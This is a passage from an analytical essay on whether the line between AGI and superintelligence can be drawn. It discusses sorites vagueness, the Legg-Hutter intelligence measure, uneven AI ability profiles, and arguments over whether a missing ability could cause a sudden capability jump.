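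We can apply the argument to superintelligence by imagining a series of possible AI systems numbered from 0 to 1,000,000. System 0 matches the median professional in every field, and system 1,000,000 easily outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts in every field. Each system is better than the one before by an amount too small for any practical test to detect.

1. System 0 is not superintelligent.
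2. If system 0 is not superintelligent, neither is system 1, because the difference between them is so small.
3. If system 1 is not superintelligent, neither is system 2, and so on up the line.
4. Therefore system 1,000,000 is not superintelligent.

The conclusion is absurd. If we instead start with the most capable system and remove a little ability at a time, the same argument "proves" just as well that system 0 is superintelligent.

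According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, since revised), a sorites argument needs a series ordered along the dimension that decides whether a word applies. Neighbours in the series must differ only slightly, and the word must clearly fit one end and not the other. For superintelligence, the single dimension is the weakest of these assumptions, because real systems are better at some things than others. The series avoids this problem by assuming that each system is equally good in all fields.

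The argument doesn't depend on developers building the systems one by one, because the systems only have to be possible. If engineers built, in one leap, a machine that was superintelligent only because of its speed, its owner could still create a similar series by slowing it down a millionth at a time. The owner would have no better idea where to stop calling it superintelligent.

### Where the argument goes wrong

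Most philosophers think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. The most obvious candidate is the assumption that one small step never makes a difference. But in ordinary logic, if that assumption is false, then some small step does make a difference, and one system is superintelligent while another almost identical to it isn't.

Timothy Williamson accepts the consequence that a vague word like "superintelligent" has a sharp cut-off. If system 612,408 is the last one that isn't superintelligent, then system 612,409 is, even though nobody could tell the two apart. The cut-off depends on how people use the word, but nobody can survey all of that use or work out what boundary it produces. Near the cut-off, even a correct judgment would be lucky, because the speaker could easily have said the same about a system on the other side.

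If Williamson is right, "superintelligence" has an exact cut-off and the fuzzy view is false. But no developer, court or forecaster could ever find it. The cut-off might also move, because it depends on how people use the word, and they use it in very different ways. A system could then start to count as superintelligent without changing. Even supporters of hidden cut-offs grant that the idea is intuitively implausible.

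A rival theory, supervaluationism, holds that a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word exact, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose a superintelligence must outperform a group of 20,000, 50,000 or 90,000 experts, in 95%, 98% or 99% of fields. Combining these gives nine exact standards.

| System | Largest group it outperforms | Share of fields | Standards met | Verdict |
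|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 experts | 99.5% | 9 of 9 | Superintelligent |
| B | 60,000 experts | 98.5% | 4 of 9 | Neither true nor false |
| C | 10,000 experts | 99.5% | 0 of 9 | Not superintelligent |

Supervaluationists accept that there is a cut-off somewhere in the line of a million systems, because every standard puts one there. But the standards put it in different places, so it isn't true of any particular system that the cut-off falls there. Critics find this hard to accept, since a claim that something exists normally needs at least one true example. The theory does explain how people can defend different cut-offs without misusing the word.

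Other philosophers let truth come in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose "this system is not superintelligent" is completely true of system 0 and loses a millionth of its truth at each step, reaching 0 at system 1,000,000. A standard rule for the truth value $v$ of "if A, then B" is

$$v(A \to B) = \min\bigl(1,\; 1 - v(A) + v(B)\bigr)$$

so each "if" statement in the argument has a truth value of 0.999999. Accepting one of them involves an error of a millionth, and accepting all million of them adds up to an error of 1, which takes the argument from a complete truth to a complete falsehood. This explains why every step looks fine and the conclusion doesn't.

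This answer is weak because the numbers need justifying, and nothing obvious makes it 0.62 true rather than 0.63 true that a system is superintelligent. Degrees of truth also require that any two cases can be ranked, which may be impossible if one system is better at biology and the other at law. And under the usual rules, "system 500,000 is superintelligent and is not superintelligent" is half true, though it looks like a contradiction.

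Diana Raffman looked at what happens when a person judges each case in such a series in order. At some point the person switches verdicts and becomes inclined to reclassify the last few cases too. Someone judging each new AI model might likewise deny for years that any was superintelligent, then accept one and decide that the previous model had also qualified. Critics reply that this describes how people behave but doesn't solve the logical puzzle.

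### Why the fuzzy zone has no exact edges

Adding a third category for borderline systems doesn't remove the problem, because it replaces one doubtful line with two, and further categories would add more. Twilight separates day from night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. Likewise, if systems 400,000 to 700,000 are borderline, then system 399,999 is clearly not superintelligent, while the almost identical system 400,000 is borderline.

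Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and some, including Crispin Wright, think it is an illusion. They point out that nobody talks about borderline cases of borderline cases. Defenders reply that people avoid the phrase because it is confusing, and that "borderline" is like any other vague word, since it has its own sorites argument.

Any stage named between AGI and superintelligence has the same vagueness. For example, Genewein and colleagues place an expert-level system there, but "expert level" is also vague, so the stage has a fuzzy boundary at each end.

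### Newman's intermediate superintelligence

In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, published by Second Thoughts around 2023, the software engineer Steve Newman described an intermediate stage that begins when AI modestly exceeds human ability at almost all economically meaningful tasks, including open-ended ones such as designing better AI. He thought most discussions skipped ahead to systems as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. He expected the intermediate stage to be messy and to last "years (if not decades)", and thought it might not end in an explosive leap.

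One reason was that AI would master different tasks at different times. Complex work breaks down into layers of smaller tasks, and differences in skill multiply across the layers. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long. A modest gain in ability can therefore turn a task from impossible to straightforward within one generation of AI. But tasks vary in difficulty, so Newman pictured AI mastering progressively harder ones rather than all of them at once.

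His other reasons concern speed. AI research mixes deep problems with routine ones, and greater intelligence may help less with the routine ones. Researchers also have to wait for data and for large clusters of chips to finish their experiments, so a million AI Einsteins working on one project would spend much of their time waiting or doing routine work. Finally, as problems become more complex, the number of possibilities to consider may grow so fast that far surpassing a talented human requires very large resources.

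Newman's remarks on what AI could do are out of date. He wrote when GPT-4 was new, and thought computers came nowhere near a competent person at software engineering and couldn't handle novel problems. Genewein and colleagues now cite AI's translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

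AI has mastered tasks at different times, which fits the ladder. But Newman guessed that complex, novel problems might come last, and with that proof AI helped to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics while still failing at things most teenagers can learn.

His estimate of the period's length has weaker support. Newman didn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research, and suggested preparing for either. The two figures could imply very different durations. He also listed advantages that could shorten the period, such as AIs' ability to copy their best team members and share memories directly. The ladder is a good reason to expect systems that are hard to classify, but it doesn't determine how long they will remain the most capable.

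### What does and doesn't follow from a fuzzy line

The difference between AGI and superintelligence can be large even if the line between them is fuzzy. The sorites argument is a paradox only because its two ends are obviously different. No one can name the day childhood ends, but a newborn is a child and a hundred-year-old isn't.

A fuzzy line is also compatible with a sudden jump in ability. "Bald" is a standard example of a vague word, but a man with a full head of hair can become clearly bald in five minutes by shaving it off. Similarly, if one AI model were clearly below superintelligence and the next clearly above it, everyone could agree on when superintelligence arrived, even though the word would still be vague.

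A fuzzy line can also be crossed quickly. If developers passed through the series of a million systems at one every 30 seconds, they would finish in less than a year. At one every ten minutes, they would need 19 years, though the steps would be just as small.

Some writers use "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, which confuses smoothness with speed. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post, argues that smooth progress might reach superintelligence sooner. Developers can use each version of a smoothly improving AI to help build the next, whereas AI that improves in one late jump may contribute little to its own development until near the end. This is a reason to treat smoothness and speed separately, though the post offers it only as a weak expectation.

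People who argue over the exact day superintelligence arrived are therefore looking for something they can't find, because either there is no such day or, if Williamson is right, nobody can know it. They may still be able to agree on a range. Computers had clearly passed human level at chess by the end of the 1990s, for example, even though no one can name the day. A forecaster can likewise predict when AI will be clearly superintelligent. "Clearly" is vague too, but that matters little if the forecast is already uncertain by years.

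It also follows that borderline systems are likely unless progress skips the fuzzy range between strong general AI and superintelligence. People could agree on every test result for such a system and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

After the Riemann proof, public figures disagreed about whether superintelligence had arrived. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns* reports that Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it "is arriving". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun objected to Musk's claim, pointing out that AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn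 to in about 20 hours. A month earlier, Alex Turner, a researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, had told an NDTV conference that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away.

Musk treated one extraordinary achievement as enough for superintelligence, while LeCun expected a superintelligence to manage ordinary tasks as well. LeCun's standard is closer to the published definitions, nearly all of which require superiority across a wide range of tasks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, goes further and defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", which means a single failure would rule a system out.

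More evidence could also settle part of the disagreement, since engineers can test whether a car drives itself safely in all conditions. The philosopher Israel Scheffler warned against declaring a question unanswerable too soon. For example, a snake's tail begins where its ribs stop, though most people would assume that it has no definite starting point.

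## Whether intelligence is one scale or many abilities

The imaginary series of a million systems was easy to rank because each system was equally good in all fields. Real AI systems are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. If a system writes better proofs than any mathematician but loses track of a week-long project, it isn't obvious whether it ranks above or below a person.

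A boundary between AGI and superintelligence has to be drawn on some scale, as one for black holes is drawn on mass. Suppose that only two abilities matter for AI, proof and negotiation, and that a typical person scores 4 at each. System A scores 5 at each, so it is above the person however the two abilities are weighted. System B scores 9 at proof and 3 at negotiation. If both count equally, B averages 6 and is above the person. If negotiation counts for nine-tenths, B averages 3.6 and is below. Whether B is "above human" therefore has no clear answer until something settles the weights.

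### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale for all possible agents in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess wins the coins. The score is

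$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, including its task. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer that somebody has to choose.
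- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

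The score is higher for systems that do well in many environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, since chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it could learn a little in almost any environment.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, though a specialised agent can beat it in a particular environment. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world and initially gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the descriptions that predicted the observation well. It then averages the future reward of every course of action over all the descriptions and takes the best next step. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so any real superintelligence would score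 below it.

Genewein and colleagues hold that the score rises smoothly with computing power "given ideal algorithms", while the profiles of real systems may stay jagged compared with people. As evidence for smoothness, they cite algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. The crudest of these are impractical because steady gains require rapidly growing amounts of computing power. The claim therefore applies to idealised programs and does not settle whether the next model a company trains will be slightly or much better than the last.

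Nobody knows where people fall on the scale either. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but wonder whether some learning algorithms might come close to people overall, since much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the senses. Without a mark for human level, the scale can't show where strong general AI or superintelligence begins.

### What the score depends on

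The score is a definition that can't be used as a test, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Joel Veness proposed a workable substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but any such test can only sample a few environments.

The weights are also poorly suited to the question of superintelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those below 100 almost completely determines an agent's score. Running a hospital or developing a vaccine would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so two systems could differ enormously at such work and still get nearly the same score.

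A deeper problem is the choice of reference machine. Changing it alters the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. This is harmless for many purposes, but a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. They designed a machine that gives enormous weight to environments that behave normally while an agent follows one particular policy, but give it no further reward once it departs from that policy. On that machine, the favoured policy scores close to the maximum, even if the policy is to do nothing. An AIXI built for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another.

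Whether the scale is smooth depends on the same choice. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one first move leads to full reward forever and another to none. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. This gap comes from the weights and has nothing to do with how the agents work.

These examples are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural. The examples don't show that a sensible choice of machine would rank an idle program above a person. But nobody has found a principled way to pick the natural machine. One attempt was to look for machines that other machines can easily imitate, but it ended in a proof that the method has no solution.

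*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg-Hutter score as one of a large family of measures that weight environments differently. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that one could restrict the score to tasks of interest to humans, though a strict restriction would forfeit many of AIXI's guarantees. They don't use the score literally. It supports their view that intelligence can continue far past human level, but it doesn't provide a cutoff between strong general AI and superintelligence.

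### One machine, several totals

Tests based on human abilities don't need a reference machine, but their designers still have to decide how much each ability counts. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, gives each of its ten abilities 10% of the total. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57%. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 90% of the marks for general knowledge, and none for storing new long-term memories.

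The same model would score 97% if only those three strong abilities counted, and 27% if only the three memory abilities did (working memory, long-term storage, and retrieval). Newer models are stronger, but the total for any uneven system will still depend on how its abilities are weighted.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that a simple average lets exceptional strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores would prevent that, but GPT-5's total would then be zero because of a single zero score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition as requiring a system to match a well-educated adult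 in every ability, in which case a system that falls short in any of them fails whatever its total.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

The weights would matter much less if all abilities rose together. Since 1904, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the shared component *g*, for general intelligence.

AI models' scores on different tests are even more closely correlated than people's. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared 19 language models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation between the models, compared with 40–60% for people. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% once Krakauer removed the trend over time. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive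 Abilities* (2026) found a figure of 75% for 156 models on ten tests, though it cautions that many of those tests measure much the same thing.

The pattern may also be weakening. On four tests, Krakauer's single number accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The later group contained just four models, so the drop is only suggestive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier study that found several distinct but correlated abilities and another that found a single general ability.

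Even if AI models' scores on different abilities were perfectly correlated, a single number would only rank the models against each other. If each new model were better than the last at both algebra and finding its way around a strange building, but algebra had started far ahead, one number would rank the models correctly. Yet for years every model would be better than people at algebra and worse than people at finding its way. The evidence for a general factor is good evidence that "more capable model" is a meaningful description, but it doesn't show when a model has passed human level.

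### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh the many possible goals and environments. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

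Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in patterns that people don't expect. It may show superhuman insight and then make an error that hardly any person would make, sometimes within the same subject. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think such an error proves a lack of general intelligence, since generally intelligent people fall for optical illusions that a machine might avoid. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of task doesn't prove broad ability.

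Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" that far exceed people in some ways and fall well short in others. Schneider argues that AI needn't pass through a humanlike stage on its way to superintelligence, so people who wait for a machine that resembles a normal person could be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, because they think every intelligence is narrow in some ways and there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". They also expect people to remain better than AI at some things for as long as human and machine minds are built differently.

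Other researchers have studied this unevenness. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a small change in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, and that users struggle to predict when. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes much of the problem to missing abilities such as metacognition, which lets people monitor their own work and correct errors.

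Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights is convincing for systems with mixed profiles. It is much weaker for a system that is better than people at everything, because every set of weights then gives the same answer, as it did for system A. Most definitions of superintelligence come close to requiring this, so they need a list of domains more than a scale. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that there is no agreed set of tasks either, and this remains a problem for any definition that allows exceptions.

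### Davis and the chimpanzees

Soon after Bostrom's book appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional and potentially unlimited quantity, and even writes differential equations for it. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought that parts of Bostrom's argument depend on it, especially the prediction that AI will move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

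Davis granted that quantities such as processing speed and memory size can grow, but said nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower machine can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. This is an argument against the idea that speed adds new abilities, but not against definitions like Genewein and colleagues', which require a superintelligence to finish in a tenth of the time.

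The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, says that Bostrom's actual claims are weaker than the ones Davis attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares concede, on the If Anyone Builds It page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, that intelligence isn't a single number and that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and that humans still far outclass chimpanzees.

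The reply answers the objection that superintelligence makes no sense without a scale, because a large enough lead in enough areas is recognisable without one. But chimpanzees and humans are far apart, so comparing them doesn't help rank a system that is ahead in six areas and behind in four. The reply also leaves Davis's point about speed unanswered, since a forecast that intelligence will double in a month makes sense only if there is some quantity that can double.

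### Ten abilities over ten years

A definition of superintelligence can avoid a single scale of intelligence by counting domains, as Bostrom's does with the phrase "virtually all domains."

Suppose that ten abilities matter, that human level is 100 points on each, and that "virtually all" means nine out of ten. Each ability climbs steadily from 0 to 200 points over two years and then stops. The first starts at year 0 and another starts each year, so the first passes human level at year 1, the second at year 2, and the last at year 10.

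| Year | Average score | Abilities at or above human level | Meets the nine-of-ten rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 150 | 8 | No |
| One day before year 9 | 169.9 | 8 | No |
| 9 | 170 | 9 | Yes |
| 10 | 190 | 10 | Yes |

Two abilities are climbing at any time between years 1 and 10, so the average rises by a steady 20 points a year. On the day the system meets the rule, at year 9, its ninth ability improves by about a quarter of a point and its average by about a twentieth. The result of applying the rule changes from "no" to "yes" that day, so there is an exact cut-off without any jump in ability.

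The date depends only on the last ability the rule requires. If the first eight had all passed human level in the first year, the system would still meet the rule at year 9. If the last two started five years late, the date would move to year 14, and the system would spend five years at twice human level in eight abilities without qualifying.

The result also depends on who draws up the list. An evaluator might split the tenth ability into five separate ones. At year 9 the system would then be ahead in 9 of 14 abilities, or 64%, and would fail a 90% rule. "Virtually all" has no agreed value either. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, illustrates the idea with a superintelligence that beats people in all but three of 20 domains, or 85%.

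Superintelligence requires more than matching people, so suppose it needs 150 points where AGI needs 100. The time between them then depends on the rule:

| Rule | AGI (100 points) | Superintelligence (150 points) | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten abilities | Year 5.5 | Year 8 | 2.5 years |
| Nine of ten abilities | Year 9 | Year 9.5 | 6 months |
| All ten abilities | Year 10 | Year 10.5 | 6 months |

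The two counting rules give a short crossing because most abilities are far above human level by the time the last ones catch up. No ability improves faster than before. Mixing the rules can reverse the order. If AGI requires all ten abilities and superintelligence requires nine, superintelligence arrives six months before AGI, while the tenth ability is still at half of human level. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that people will always keep some advantage, the tenth ability might never reach human level. The system would then become a superintelligence at year 9.5 and never become an AGI.

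In practice the dates would be less exact, because each ability has its own fuzzy boundary. Law, for example, is a collection of tasks, and a system may draft contracts better than any lawyer but misread a simple letter from a client. An evaluator would have to decide how many legal tasks count as virtually all of them before judging whether the system had met the threshold in law.

### How jagged profiles widen the zone of disagreement

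If all ten abilities had improved together over the same eleven years, they would all have passed 100 points at year 5.5. Judges would then have named the same date for AGI whether they looked at the average, required nine abilities to pass or required all ten. With the jagged profile, their dates range from year 5.5 to year 10. Competent judges can therefore disagree for four and a half years because of the unevenness alone, even if they accept every test result and use the same human standard.

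The two judges disagree most at year 8, when the system is at twice human level in seven abilities, at human level in one, and lacks the other two. The judge who uses the average would call it a superintelligence, and the judge who insists on all ten abilities would say it isn't yet an AGI.

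## Whether a missing ability could cause a sudden jump

In the ten-ability example, a missing ability delayed the label "superintelligence" but had no effect on the other nine. Some missing abilities also limit the others. An engineer who forgets each day's work overnight gets little benefit from being good at physics, and curing the memory loss would improve everything the engineer does. If AI lacks such an ability, acquiring it could cause a sudden jump. The main evidence that intelligence can work this way comes from the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

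### Similar brains, very different results

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the argument on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and people have no extra "engineering" module.
2. The biggest visible difference is size. Human brains are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex.
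3. These differences built up gradually over many generations.
4. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees have built nothing comparable.
5. So small changes to a brain can add up to an enormous change in what its owner can do.
6. If this happened with brains, it can probably happen with AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the change to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to $k$ new neutrons on average, a starting number $N_0$ becomes, after $n$ generations,

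$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 if $k$ is 0.999 but grow to about 22 billion if $k$ is 1.001. The physics of each collision is the same in both cases.

Crossing a threshold like this doesn't guarantee fast growth. With $k$ at 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. Doubling is still very quick in uranium, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but it would take centuries in a process with one generation a year.

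Nobody knows what made the difference in humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it was communication, abstract concepts, or a mixture of abilities that worked only once each was good enough. If Anyone Builds It also suggests that current AI may make up for a missing "spark" of generality with huge amounts of practice and memorisation. One new algorithm might supply that spark, or developers might need four more breakthroughs.

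Greater size alone is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. That is like repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzees to humans five or six times. The models became far more useful, but no single increase of that kind made a difference like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

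### What evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or passing on knowledge, so it could easily miss simple changes that would have made them much better at these things. Qualities that nobody selects for can change abruptly. For example, a phone's battery life improves a little with each model because phone makers compete on it, but its usefulness as a doorstop could double from one model to the next because nobody is designing for that.

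AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise fairly steadily. If generality is very helpful, developers will build it in as early as they can, even if the resulting system is slow or expensive. The first general AI would then be weaker than a person.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about the essay, Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for doesn't explain why such a powerful change was available. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but those brains can also design nuclear plants. Evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a given time. He concluded that there must be some fairly compact change to a chimpanzee-like brain that enables work in many fields at once.

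Yudkowsky also denied that a nearly complete design works nearly as well as a complete one. He pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano replied that people usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it matters much, and then improve it. He thought progress could be faster in areas where people had spent little money, but expected general AI to come from an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. He gave the example of OpenAI's Codex, then a new coding assistant, which he considered not yet useful, and expected a series of slightly better assistants to follow. Once AI matched people in a field, he thought it might take about a year, rather than weeks, for its impact to double.

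Coding assistants have since improved over many versions, much as Christiano expected. This supports his view about how the kind of AI companies were already building would improve. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose claim is about something developers may not have found yet.

The two partly agree about how general AI would begin. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that the first general AI would have a less sophisticated "brain" than our ancestors had when they became generally intelligent. But it might already write code and do exact arithmetic, and its developers could give it a hundred times more computing power, so its weak stage could be short.

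Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. Christiano's argument needs both to be true, which has a 15% chance if they are independent. Ngo called his estimates very rough. Even if Christiano's argument fails, that wouldn't prove that AI abilities will jump suddenly, and Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

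One of his reasons for doubt is that researchers do overlook good ideas. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in the book *Perceptrons*. Another reason is that most of a modern AI system's details emerge in training and are not designed by its developers. If developers train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, they aren't selecting for those abilities directly, so the abilities could change abruptly, as they did in our ancestors.

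A reader of Ngo's essay responded that developers' goal matters more than their skill, and that even clumsy developers would make steady progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. This is a good reply for abilities that developers can recognise in a weak form, but it doesn't help with an ability that is useless until it is nearly complete.

### Culture as the missing ability

Accumulated culture may explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but people inherit discoveries from thousands of earlier generations. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo also said that the leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift that won't occur in AI training.

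The timing fits this explanation. People with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years before they built cities, so the brain alone wasn't enough to produce cities.

But culture may have had its own threshold. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes much more useful as people copy each other more accurately. If each learner has a chance $p$ of copying a skill correctly, a skill passed down a chain of learners reaches an average of $1/(1-p)$ people, including the first.

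| Chance of copying correctly | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 people |
| 90% | 10 people |
| 95% | 20 people |
| 99% | 100 people |

Suppose each person with a skill teaches it to 1.1 others on average. If 90% of learners copy it correctly, each person passes it on to 0.99 others, and the skill eventually dies out. If 95% do, each person passes it on to 1.045 others, and the skill spreads. A small improvement in copying could therefore determine whether knowledge accumulates, much as a little more uranium can determine whether a chain reaction grows.

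AI models learn from human writing from the start, so they have already passed this threshold. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI. They suggest long-term memory and continuous learning as other possible missing abilities.

An AI that forgets what it learned on each job is in some ways like a chimpanzee whose discoveries are lost when it dies. If developers found a reliable way for all copies of an AI to keep and share what each one learns, AI might gain something like its own culture. So although the cultural explanation is good evidence that AI won't repeat the human jump in the same way, a different kind of jump is still possible.

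### Generality as a switch

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) restates the "core AGI hypothesis", Ben Goertzel's name for the idea that building AI with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "qualitatively different" from building narrower AI. He says most researchers in the older AGI community worked from some version of this assumption, while many who came to the subject through deep learning expect to reach general AI by gradual improvement.

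Goertzel's hypothesis leaves open how quickly anyone could cross the gap. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis (2023) makes the stronger claim that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that acquiring it eventually leads to a dramatic jump in ability.

Ruthenis compares generality to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, and a system that falls just short cannot. Ruthenis argues that people can similarly understand anything with a mathematical description, because they can replace many details with a simpler concept, for example by thinking of thousands of traders as one market.

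Suppose someone forgot noughts and crosses, then heard the rules and had an hour to think. Ruthenis expects that the person would soon see that the centre square is valuable, without playing a practice game. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to plan with a new concept without first learning by trial and error.

The switch might not be visible immediately, because the general part of an AI could start with little computing power and older learned behaviors could often override it. But developers may already be giving their models far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence needs. In that case, Ruthenis thinks the first general AI could become strongly superintelligent within a few steps of a single training run.

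A commenter on the essay objects that even very simple machines are Turing-complete, and that most progress beyond that point has come from more memory and better programs. The commenter suggests that general reasoning could be similar, and that many animals might already have it but lack the knowledge people have accumulated. Ruthenis answers that general reasoning is useful only to a system with a complex model of the world, so simple systems would have gained nothing by developing it.

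The comparison with Turing-completeness shows that some important properties are all-or-nothing, but not that general intelligence is one of them. The claim that general intelligence is all-or-nothing is also hard to test because, as Ruthenis accepts, a weak general AI could look just like an advanced AI without generality.

Ruthenis counted the lack of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence that the language models of 2023 weren't general. That evidence no longer applies to current models, since Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Either language models have become general without an obvious moment of change, or AI can contribute to major breakthroughs without the kind of generality Ruthenis describes.

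### Byrnes's 30 person-years

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, expects a new kind of AI to cause a jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human brain has. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they run more or less one learning algorithm. The design has to be simple enough for our genes to specify, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to it.

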